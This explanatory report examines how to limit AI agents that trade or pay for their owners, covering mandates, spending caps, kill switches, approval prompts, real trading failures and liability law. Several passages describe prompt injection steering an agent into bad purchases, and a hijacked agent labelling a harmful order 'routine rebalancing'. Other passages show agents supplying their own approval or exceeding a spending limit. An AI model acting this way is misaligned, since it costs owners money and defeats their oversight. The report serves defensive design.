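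However, the signature does not prove that the owner was the one using the key, or that the owner understood the terms. Malware on the owner's computer could have signed the mandate. AP2 also lets the company behind the agent sign with its own key after asking the owner. The merchant then has the company's assurance that the owner agreed, but not the owner's signature.

A signature also doesn't show that the purchase was a good one. The agent could buy two seats behind a pillar for $180 and pass every check. It could even choose them because of a prompt injection on a web page that praised those seats. The owner's conditions would stop the agent from buying a television instead, but they can rule out seats with a blocked view only if the owner included a condition about the view.

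*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written for ChainIT, which sells software for checking authority, points out that an agent can also produce a valid signature after the person it acts for has lost the right to spend the money. Suppose an employee authorises a purchasing agent and then moves to another department. The old mandate still carries a genuine signature, and a supplier who checks only that the signature is valid will accept it.

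### Reusing an authorisation and taking it back

A valid message can cause harm if someone sends it twice. If the rebalancing agent signs an order to sell $240 of bitcoin, anyone with a copy could try to submit it again and sell another $240. Hyperliquid prevents this by storing the 100 highest nonces from each key and rejecting any new nonce that matches one of them or is lower than all of them. It also rejects nonces more than two days behind the current time or more than one day ahead.

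This protection can fail when an owner reuses an old key. Hyperliquid may delete its list of nonces after the owner removes the agent, the agent expires or the account runs out of money. If the owner removes an agent on Tuesday morning and approves the same key again that afternoon, Hyperliquid may no longer recognise Monday's order as a repeat. The two-day limit keeps this risk brief if the nonce is based on the time of signing. Using a new key for each approval removes the risk, and Hyperliquid strongly recommends doing so.

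AP2's open mandates raise a similar problem, because many different baskets could satisfy the same mandate. An agent with permission to spend $200 on tickets could show the mandate to two merchants and buy a pair from each. Version 0.2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A merchant can't see what the agent does at another shop. The credential provider is better placed to stop the second purchase if both payments go through it and it keeps a record.

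Even that record can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose $200 remains in the budget and each request is for $180. If the provider checks the budget for both before recording either, it approves $360. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the provider set aside the $180 as part of the first check, leaving $20 for the next request. The agent would then receive a credential that works once, for that exact payment.

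Revocation is easiest where one venue keeps the list of approved keys. When an owner removes an agent on Hyperliquid, the exchange checks every later order against the updated list. The owner still has to notice a problem before they can respond by removing the agent.

A signed mandate is harder to take back, because a merchant can check its signature without contacting anyone. If a mandate runs until Friday and the owner cancels it on Wednesday, a merchant who hasn't heard may still accept the purchase on Thursday. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task. The merchant or payment firm could also ask a central service whether the mandate is still valid, but this adds a delay and stops purchases if the service is down. Blackburn and colleagues suggest relying on a recently saved status for low-risk payments and asking for the current one when more is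 at stake.

Revocation is harder still when agents delegate to other agents. Zhou and Zhang warn that a helper agent can keep working after the agent that delegated to it has changed its plan. They also describe VERA, a system that records who authorised whom and keeps an agent's access open as long as one independent authorisation remains. If the owner revokes agent A's authority, A's helper, B, loses the authority it got from A. But if the owner had separately authorised B, B can continue until the owner revokes that permission too.

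## How much loss do caps on size, rate and total prevent?

An agent can keep trading until its owner notices a problem and revokes its authority. Caps limit how much it can lose in the meantime. A cap can apply to a single order, to all orders over a period, or to the loss itself.

### A cap on each order

Suppose a fault makes the rebalancing agent buy $500 of bitcoin, sell it again, and repeat. The owner has set a cap of $500 an order, so the exchange accepts every one. Each trade still costs something, because the exchange charges a fee and buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. Let c be the cap on one order, r the number of orders a minute, T the number of minutes before somebody stops the agent, and s the cost per dollar traded. Then:

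maximum loss = s × c × r × T

If the agent places ten $500 orders a minute, it trades $300,000 in an hour. That is thirty times the value of the owner's $10,000 account, which is possible because each sale frees the money for the next purchase. If trading costs 1% of the amount traded, the owner loses $3,000, even though no order exceeded the size cap.

A cap on each order therefore doesn't limit the total loss by itself. Halving it to $250 doesn't reduce the loss if the agent sends twice as many orders. A limit of one order a minute would cut the hour's loss to $300. The time T is harder to control, because it depends on when the owner checks the account. If the fault starts as the owner goes to bed, the calculated loss for eight hours at ten orders a minute is $24,000, so the agent would lose nearly the whole account by morning.

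The cost s can also be far above 1%. In the earlier example of a coin bought at five times its worth, s was 80%, so one $500 order would lose $400. Restricting the agent to liquid markets keeps s low, which makes every other cap more effective.

### Caps on totals and on losses

A cap on the total replaces c × r × T with a fixed number. If the exchange allows $1,000 of orders in any 24 hours, the faulty agent places two orders and loses $10. But it can do the same the next day, and would lose $300 in a month if nobody noticed. A daily cap works better combined with a monthly one, and British bank consents already allow this combination.

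A cap on total payments also limits the owner's loss, since the agent can't lose more than it sends. In trading, losses can exceed a cap on the total because the account's existing holdings can also fall in value. If bitcoin falls by 30%, the owner's $6,000 of bitcoin loses $1,800 even if the agent places no orders.

The owner could instead have the exchange stop the agent once the account has lost $200. The faulty agent loses $5 on each order, so the exchange would stop it after 40 orders, or four minutes. This table compares the limits over the same hour, with trading costs of 1%.

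| Limits in force | Amount traded | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 an order | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| $500 an order, one order a minute | $30,000 | $300 |
| $500 an order, stop after a $200 loss | $20,000 | $200 |
| $500 an order, $1,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000 | $10 |

The loss rule comes third here, but the owner can set it without guessing what will go wrong. Its main weakness is that ordinary price changes set it off. A 3.3% fall in bitcoin costs this account about $200, and the rule would then stop the agent just when it should be buying. The owner can avoid this by measuring losses against what the account would have been worth if the agent had not traded that day, so that only the agent's own trading counts.

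A loss rule also acts only after money has been lost. If the account is down $195 and the agent spends its next $500 on a coin at five times its worth, the total loss is $595. And the exchange has to choose which price to use when valuing the account. While the overpriced coin still trades at $5, the account seems to have lost nothing on the purchase, and by the time the price drops to $1, the thief has been paid. Loss rules therefore work best alongside a cap on each order and a list of permitted markets.

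### When the loss exceeds the balance

If the agent can borrow, the owner can lose more than the $10,000 in the account. Suppose the exchange lets the agent hold $100,000 of bitcoin against that $10,000. A 12% fall in the price then costs $12,000, which takes the whole balance and leaves a debt of $2,000. Exchanges that lend usually sell the position before the balance runs out, but the price can jump past the level at which they meant to sell.

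Short selling has no maximum loss. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and must later buy it back. If the agent sells at $20 and buys back at $60, it loses $40 on a $20 sale. For both kinds of borrowing, a cap has to count the full size of the position. A $500 cap that counted only the owner's deposit would let the agent take a $5,000 position at ten times leverage.

When a customer can't pay, the broker bears the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites Southwest Securities, a broker that reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after one of its customers, another broker, went far over its credit limits.

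### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code on one server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the details, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into many smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting for switching Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

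When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Knight's average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have caught nothing. The damage came from how fast Knight traded and how long it continued. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A formula that assumes a fixed cost per dollar traded will therefore underestimate the loss when a program trades heavily enough to move the market.

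Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could refuse an order. Its main monitoring tool showed trades after they happened, displayed no limits and sent no alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing as the market opened. Before the open, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, and nobody had acted on them.

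Knight's staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because Power Peg started running on those servers too. Another group at the firm had trading strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit, but the router had no such control.

### A limit outside the program

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010, and it applied to brokers from July 2011. Knight paid $12 million for breaking it, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

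Before the rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. By one estimate, 38% of American share trading used this "naked" access. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. The calculation is the same as for the rebalancing agent, with c at $6,000.

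The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. A broker must refuse any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. It must also refuse orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. A tool like Knight's can't do this because it only displayed completed trades.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may buy the software from another company, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates, and only the broker's staff may change the limits. The SEC objected that a customer in charge of its own limits would be "policing itself". A broker may hand certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better.

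Knight's case shows why a limit has to be enforced outside the program it limits. Power Peg's counter was part of Power Peg's own code, so a change to that code removed the limit and left the trading function in place. An AI agent that keeps its own tally of spending has the same weakness. If the model misreads a confirmation and thinks an order failed, it may send the order again and leave the first one out of its tally.

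The running total is safer on the exchange's servers, where the agent can't edit it. The limit also has to be enforced at a point that every order must pass through. Knight's monitoring tool was outside the router, but it couldn't block orders.

An exchange's limit also covers only that exchange. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a total limit of $1 million and access to five markets. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each market, but it can't raise one limit just because the customer has left another unused. Likewise, an owner who sets a $1,000 daily cap at each of five exchanges has allowed a total of $5,000 a day. To hold the agent to $1,000 a day in total, the owner would have to set each cap at $200.

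### Counting what is still pending

A running total can fail if it includes only completed trades. Suppose the agent has a $1,000 daily cap and places eight orders, each to buy $500 of bitcoin if the price drops by 5%. None has gone through yet, so the running total is still zero and the exchange accepts all eight. If the price then drops that far, the agent buys $4,000 of bitcoin. Knight's position limits also ignored orders still waiting in the market.

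Goldman Sachs asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades. The SEC refused, because a program that sends orders rapidly can soon build up a large exposure. It did let brokers count a waiting order at less than its full value if their models show that few such orders go through. If only a tenth usually do, a broker might count $1,000 of orders as $100. This is reasonable on a quiet day, but in a crash, when the limit matters most, many waiting buy orders go through at once and the discounted figure understates the broker's exposure.

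Payments raise the same problem, as with the two $180 requests that both passed a check against a $200 budget. Open Finance UAE's *Release Notes* describe how version 1.1 of the Emirati standard dealt with it. The earlier version required the shared platform between providers and banks to add a payment to the customer's total once it had succeeded. But the platform checks the payment before sending it to the bank, so it cannot know whether the payment will succeed. Version 1.1 adds the payment as soon as it is pending and subtracts it if the bank rejects it.

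For example, a customer with a limit of 1,000 dirhams has spent 700 when two requests for 200 arrive together. The platform counts the first as pending, which brings the total to 900, and refuses the second because it would raise the total to 1,100. If the bank then rejects the first for lack of funds, the total returns to 700 and the provider can try the second again. This works only if the platform checks the total and adds the payment in a single step.

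### Kill switches and silent programs

A kill switch stops a program's trading at once, usually by refusing new orders and cancelling open ones. Knight had no procedure for halting its router and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router first would have been much cheaper. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA now asks brokers about their controls, including kill switches.

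A switch that a person has to press shortens the time between noticing a fault and stopping it, but not the time it takes to notice. An automatic trigger, such as the $200 loss rule, shortens both. The switch should work without the program's cooperation, so the owner should use the exchange's settings and not just type "stop" to the agent. A switch also doesn't undo trades already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions to close.

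With a dead man's switch like Kraken's, the exchange cancels a program's open orders if the program stops restarting a countdown. The program typically sets the countdown to 60 seconds and restarts it every 20 seconds. Either a crash or a lost internet connection can let the countdown run out, so the exchange may cancel an order that the owner was relying on to sell if the price fell.

A countdown that cancels orders when a program goes silent wouldn't have stopped Knight's router, which was never silent. A runaway program can keep restarting the countdown while it loses money. The owner can improve this by having a second program restart the countdown only after checking that the agent's recent trades match its instructions. The exchange would then cancel the orders after a failed check as well as after a crash. It would also have to refuse new orders, or the faulty agent could place them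 again.

### The cost of a tight cap

Tight caps block orders that the owner wants, and people respond by loosening them. Citigroup's London trading firm had an automatic control that suspended orders in a stock once its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing widely, staff raised this limit to 15%. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years.

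On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the number into the wrong box and created orders for $444 billion. Other controls stopped most of them, and the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million. The FCA found that the old 5% setting would have suspended more of the orders. Citigroup restored that setting four days later.

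Another of Citigroup's limits blocked any single order above $2 billion, but this was too loose to matter because it was about 34 times the size of the whole sale the trader intended. The London system had no firm limit on the total value of a group of orders, though the New York desk had had one since 2013. Poorly chosen limits are still common. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists unreasonable credit and capital thresholds among the faults FINRA found at brokers.

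A cap can even cause a loss by leaving a job half done. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, describes a case at the same Citigroup firm in May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got one part through before the close. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. An agent that has to sell one coin to buy another could get stuck halfway in the same way.

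One remedy is to make every limit increase temporary. FINRA asks brokers whether they have automatic controls that reverse temporary increases. Such controls would have returned Citigroup's 15% limit to 5% without anyone having to remember to reset it.

Another way is to work out the cap from the job. With $6,000 of bitcoin and $4,000 of cash, the trade needed to return to 60% bitcoin is $2,400 times the percentage change in bitcoin's price. If the agent rebalances at most once a day, a cap of $1,200 on each order and on each day's total covers any move of up to 50% in either direction. The faulty agent from the start of this section could then lose only $12 a day. If bitcoin moves by more than 50% in a day, the exchange will refuse the full trade, but by then most owners would want to look at the account themselves.

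## When does asking the owner to approve each action help?

A cap blocks every order above it, including the ones the owner wants. The venue could instead hold the order and ask the owner, who may know that bitcoin really has halved and that the large trade is right. An approval is the owner's consent to one particular action before it happens. European payment law has required something like this for years, and its rules have had to cover what the customer must see, who may authenticate the customer, and when a payment can go ahead without approval.

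### Strong customer authentication

In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally apply strong customer authentication when a customer pays online. The Council of the EU's April 2026 compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation defines this as a check based on at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows, such as a PIN; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. The pieces of evidence must be independent, so that a thief who gets one, for example by learning a PIN through a fake website, is no closer to getting the other.

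This check proves who the owner is, but not what they agreed to. For online payments, the law therefore also requires dynamic linking, which ties the owner's approval to one amount and one payee. Suppose the owner pays £180 to a concert hall. The bank's app shows the amount and the payee, and the owner confirms with a fingerprint. This produces a code valid only for that amount and payee. If malware then changes the amount to £1,800 or substitutes another account, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank refuses it.

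Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. The owner's code would still be valid if the agent had put the wrong seats in the basket. AP2's mandates, by contrast, include a fingerprint of the basket. Dynamic linking also doesn't help if the payee is a fraud. An agent fooled by a fake ticket shop can propose a payment to it, and the owner will see the correct amount and the shop's real name.

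According to the April text, the European Commission concluded that strong customer authentication had been highly successful in reducing fraud. The finding comes from a time when people made their own purchases, so it is better evidence about preventing fraud with stolen passwords than about preventing agents' mistakes.

The law doesn't require authentication every time money moves. A customer who gives a lasting consent authenticates only when setting it up. Under the April text, a bank would authenticate a customer who uses a budgeting app only on the app's first access, unless the bank suspects fraud. The app would then authenticate the customer about every 180 days. The text does require authentication for some actions that move no money, such as raising a spending limit online or changing a password or contact details. A thief who can raise the limit or redirect the bank's warnings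 can take much more afterwards.

### Letting the provider check the customer

Opening the bank's app for every purchase is slow. With delegated authentication, the payment provider verifies the customer's identity instead, and the bank relies on the result.

Open Banking's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026) describes a British version. The customer first sets up a VRP consent at the bank in the usual way. For each later payment, the customer specifies the payee, sees the details in the provider's app, and authenticates there or with a third party. The approval is linked to that amount and payee, and the bank still enforces the consent's limits.

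Approving each payment would suit the agent that looks for a good dinner nearby, because nobody knows the payee in advance. The owner could approve "£27 to this restaurant" in the provider's app, without opening the bank's app. But the owner has to be present for every payment, so an agent could not use this method to buy tickets while the owner sleeps.

The bank also has to trust the provider's word that the customer was there. If the provider also makes the AI agent, the same company chooses the payment and vouches that the customer approved it. The EU text would require a contract between the customer's bank and any technical company that verifies customers on the bank's behalf. For phone wallets, the bank would also have the right to audit the wallet company's security.

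### May an AI agent's purchase skip the check?

The new EU regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still had to vote, and the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. The regulation must then be signed and published, and it enters into force twenty days after publication, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* says the regulation's measures will start 18 to 21 months after publication, which would be the second half of 2028 if publication comes in early 2027. Until then, the EU's 2015 directive applies, which also requires strong customer authentication. The new regulation will not apply to the UK,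 which has its own version of the older rules.

Under the new text, the obvious way for an agent to avoid the check would be to treat its purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, which is a payment that a shop starts itself under a mandate from the customer, such as a gym's monthly fee. The customer authenticates when setting up the mandate online with the bank's involvement, and later payments need no further check.

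Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase the customer asked for doesn't qualify as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment, but an MIT must not need any specific action by the customer. The customer must also have given the mandate to the shop, under an agreement with it, whereas a customer who uses an agent usually gives the mandate to the agent. The exemption also covers only payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

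This is one practitioner's reading and no court has tested it, but it follows the wording closely. It also seems to rule out the concert tickets that an agent buys overnight under instructions signed in advance. The owner is asleep when the payment happens, but the shop holds no mandate from them.

Berryman thinks a standing mandate to the shop would still work. An owner could authenticate once to let one grocer charge for whatever the agent orders. The April text adds a similar route for bank transfers. The customer's bank could make recurring payments at the payee's request without a fresh check if the customer authenticated when instructing the bank and had agreed on the frequency and amounts with the payee. Both routes suit shops the owner knows in advance.

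Some other purchases may be exempt from the check because they are small or low-risk. The European Banking Authority, which will draft the exemptions, may base them on the risk of fraud, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. A bank can always authenticate the customer anyway.

Labelling the payment differently does not help either. Card companies authenticate online purchases through 3-D Secure, whose messages have a field for the type of payment. A firm can mark an agent's purchase as "Other payment", but Berryman points out that the field records only what the requesting firm calls the payment.

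### Approvals at Robinhood

European payment rules don't cover orders to buy shares through an American broker, so designers of trading agents have had to decide for themselves when to ask the owner for approval. Robinhood now advertises that approvals are on by default, but they weren't at first.

Robinhood let customers opt in to approving every credit card purchase when it opened to outside agents on 27 May 2026. For trades, it promised only that agents would show a preview "when appropriate". Robinhood warns on its support pages that if a customer tells an agent to act without asking, the agent can place trades without confirmation.

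Robinhood announced its own agents in September and describes trade approvals for them as "turned on by default". Finder also ties that default to the in-app agents. Customers who connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT may not be able to use trade approvals yet, because Robinhood is rolling them out to those customers gradually. Two people with the same kind of account can therefore have quite different protection, depending on whose agent they use.

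A preview in a chat window is also weaker than an approval that the broker enforces. With a preview, the model decides whether to show the order, reads the owner's reply and then sends the order. If the model misreads "not yet" as "yes", the broker receives the same request it would have received after a real yes. If Robinhood's servers hold the order until the owner taps a button in Robinhood's app, that misreading can't release the order.

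### Approvals at Kraken

Kraken's agent software requires the owner's approval for orders, withdrawals and transfers, and it relies on the client, the AI application that connects to it, to ask for that approval. When the model tries to place an order, Kraken's server has the client show the owner a prompt, and the order goes ahead only if the owner accepts.

Some clients cannot show Kraken's approval prompt. For these clients, the server runs the call as soon as the model includes "acknowledged: true" in its request, so the same model both requests and approves the order. An owner who has read that every order needs approval could easily miss this. Kraken tells owners to rely on these clients' own approval prompts, if they have any. Owners can also turn off Kraken's approvals entirely when they start the server.

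The setting may still prevent a few accidents, because having to write "acknowledged" may prompt the model to recheck a careless order. It doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an attacker who can get the model to buy an obscure token can also get it to add that word to the request.

### An approval the agent cannot supply

Asking the owner to approve each action helps only if the agent cannot supply the approval itself. An owner can test this by supposing that an attacker fully controls the model and asking whether the action could still go ahead without a person's approval.

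| Form of approval | Could the agent supply it? |
|---|---|
| The model shows a preview in the chat and waits for a reply | Yes. It can skip the preview or misread the reply |
| The model marks its Kraken request as acknowledged | Yes |
| Kraken's prompt appears in the client | Not through the request itself, but possibly if the agent can click on the owner's screen |
| The owner confirms in the bank's app with a fingerprint | No, unless the agent also controls the phone or can change how the bank authenticates the owner |

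Whether approval prompts help depends on what else the agent can reach. A bank might authenticate the owner with a password and a code sent by text message. If the owner has saved the password in a browser the agent uses, and the laptop displays text messages, the agent can supply both. The bank would then see a valid authentication even though no person had approved the action. The law's definition refers to things that *only* the customer knows or possesses, which is no longer true once the owner shares them with an agent. The prompt should therefore go to a device that the agent cannot operate, much like AP2's trusted surface.

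Passing the test doesn't make an approval informed. A person can give a genuine yes to something they have misunderstood.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The wallet the thieves emptied required signatures from several people, who provided them.

Bybit published investigations by the security companies Sygnia and Verichains that explain how this happened. Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by a company called Safe. The thieves had planted code on that site that acted only on certain wallets, including Bybit's. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, the site displayed the transfer they expected, but the code sent them a different transaction to sign, one that replaced the program controlling the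 wallet. Once it was signed, the thieves could empty the wallet without further approval. They removed their code from the site about two minutes later.

No software had forged the approvals, so the theft passes the test in the previous section. The signatures were also mathematically valid and covered the exact transaction that the blockchain carried out. However, the website showed the signers something different from that transaction. Their separate hardware devices showed the transaction only as technical data that a person could not easily interpret, so the website was their only readable account of what they were signing.

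Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless employee, but it adds little when every signer relies on the same website, because they all see the same false information if that site displays it. For the same reason, the law requires the pieces of evidence used in strong customer authentication to be independent of each other. Bybit's signers needed displays that were independent in the same way.

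A simpler version of this danger arises if the AI agent writes the approval prompt. A web page that tricks the rebalancing agent into spending $8,000 on an obscure coin can also get it to describe the order as "routine rebalancing". The venue should instead use ordinary code to write the prompt from the order it is about to carry out, and either leave out the agent's explanation or clearly label it as the agent's.

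### How often people say yes

People also approve things they haven't read. The best published figures come from programming agents, which ask before they change files or run commands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are harmful. A user who refuses 70 requests, including all five harmful ones, approves 93% of them. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but would let through four or five of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to measure how often people refuse requests that are known to be harmful.

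In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This works reasonably well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it works badly for a market order, which may be complete before the owner finishes reading the notification.

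Too many approval requests can also overwhelm a careful owner. The faulty agent in the last section placed ten orders a minute. If the owner needs ten seconds to check each one, reviewing an hour of its orders takes 100 minutes.

Tighter limits on an agent's access can reduce the number of approval prompts. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use, permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little harm inside those limits.

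### What to put to the owner

Approval prompts are best kept for actions that are rare, large or hard to reverse, with caps and allowlists covering the rest. The rebalancing agent's owner could allow trades of up to $500 automatically, require approval for larger ones, and keep the $1,200 cap from the last section. The $240 sale would then need no approval, and Bitcoin would have to move by about 21% between rebalances before the owner saw a prompt. The owner will probably read a prompt that appears only once or twice a year.

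The $500 approval threshold should apply to the day's total as well as to each order. Otherwise a faulty or hijacked agent could sell $1,200 of bitcoin in three orders of $400 without the owner's approval.

However, size alone is a poor guide to which actions need approval, because some small actions give an agent lasting power. Adding a withdrawal address moves no money, but it determines where money can go afterwards. The transaction that Bybit's staff signed didn't need to move any ether. An agent should therefore need the owner's approval each time it adds a payee or withdrawal address, raises a limit, adds another agent or changes the approval rules. These actions are rare in normal use, so this adds few prompts.

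The prompt also has to contain something the owner can check. Nobody can judge a 64-character string. "Buy 1,600 coins" is readable but doesn't help an owner who has never heard of the coin. "Buy 1,600 coins at $5 each; last week's price was $1" shows the problem even to that owner. For the rebalancing agent, the most useful line might be "After this trade you will hold 60% bitcoin and 40% cash," because the owner set those percentages in the original instruction.

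Approvals for trades also need a time limit, unlike approvals for payments, because prices change. A £180 payment is still £180 if the owner approves it hours later, but if the agent proposes buying bitcoin at noon and the owner approves at six, the order may no longer make sense. The trading equivalent of dynamic linking would tie the approval to the market, the direction, the quantity and the worst acceptable price, and would let it expire after a few minutes.

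## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority?

An owner sometimes approves the wrong purchase, and many purchases never reach an approval prompt, so somebody has to bear the resulting losses. Law and contracts settle much of this in advance, because few people would carry a debit card if they had to bear the whole loss when a thief emptied the account. The rules also affect how hard each side tries to prevent losses, since a bank that has to refund stolen money has a reason to look for theft.

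Most of these rules were written to deal with theft. Suppose an owner gives an AI agent the details of a card with a $1,000 limit and tells it to spend up to $200 on a flight, but the agent buys a $600 ticket. Nobody stole the card, the bank processed the payment correctly, and the airline will carry the passenger. Who pays the extra $400?

### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with the same problem in human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the owner wants, based on what the owner has said or done. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it may act for the owner because of something the owner said or did.

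Suppose the agent is a human assistant with actual authority to spend up to $200, and the owner once told the airline that this assistant books all their travel. Because the airline never heard about the limit, the assistant probably has apparent authority to buy the $600 ticket, and the owner must pay for it. The owner can then claim the extra $400 from the assistant, who had a duty to follow instructions. If the owner had never given the airline any reason to believe the assistant had authority to buy the ticket, the owner would owe nothing and the airline would have to seek payment from the assistant.

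An owner who finds out about the $600 and takes the flight anyway has accepted the purchase, which lawyers call ratification. An owner who objects should therefore cancel quickly, which would often be the simplest way out. American rules generally require airlines to allow free cancellation, or a free hold on the fare, for 24 hours after a booking made at least a week before departure.

### When the agent is software

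Software fits this scheme badly because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. On that view, the $600 ticket is the owner's purchase, just as if the owner had clicked the wrong fare. The airline gets paid, as it would with a human assistant. But the owner cannot recover $400 from a program, which has no money and owes no legal duties. The owner can only seek the money from the company behind the program, whose terms usually exclude such claims.

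Singapore's courts faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading firm's program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the firm sued. Quoine argued that the trades were made by mistake and that the firm must have known this. Because a program can't know anything, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. They found no such knowledge, and Quoine lost.

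That method works when a programmer has fixed the trading rules in advance. It helps less with the flight, because nobody decided in advance to pay $600. The owner wrote "$200", and the model's developers did not know about the trip.

Apparent authority may still be a useful concept because it focuses on what the airline could reasonably believe. If the agent only enters card details on a website, the airline has no reason to suspect a limit. But if the agent presents a signed mandate for $200 and the airline charges $600, the airline can hardly claim that the owner seemed to agree to that price.

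### American payment law

Whether the owner owes the airline is a separate matter from whether the bank must refund the owner. In the United States, Regulation E governs refunds for debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, but one who reports later can lose more.

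The agent had "actual authority" to spend only $200, but that limit may not protect the owner, because the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or another means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the authority given is fully liable until the bank receives that notice.

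The owner of the $600 ticket therefore has a weak claim, however a court classifies the agent. If the program is only a tool, the owner made the payment. If the company running the program made the payment, the exclusion applies because the owner gave that company the card details. The bank could also argue that the owner benefited by receiving a ticket.

If the owner tells the bank on Monday that the agent may no longer use the card, the bank can't rely on the exclusion for a purchase the agent makes on Tuesday. The bank can still rely on it if the owner only deletes the agent's app on Monday without telling the bank.

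It is harder to say who bears the loss from prompt injection. If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing the card number and then uses it, the case resembles ordinary theft, because under the commentary a transfer is unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access by fraud. If planted text makes the agent itself pay the attacker, the bank can argue that the owner's tool made the payment. The regulation doesn't clearly settle this, so an owner's right to a refund might depend on whether the attacker or the agent entered the card number.

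Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The Act's official commentary has a similar rule for people who exceed the authority a cardholder gave them. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for something the seller failed to deliver as agreed, but that doesn't help here, because the airline sold the ticket the agent ordered.

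### British payment law

Suppose the same thing happens in Britain, with a £200 instruction, a £600 ticket and a debit card. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies having consented, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

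The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or in some cases all of it if they were grossly negligent. But if the bank failed to apply required strong customer authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

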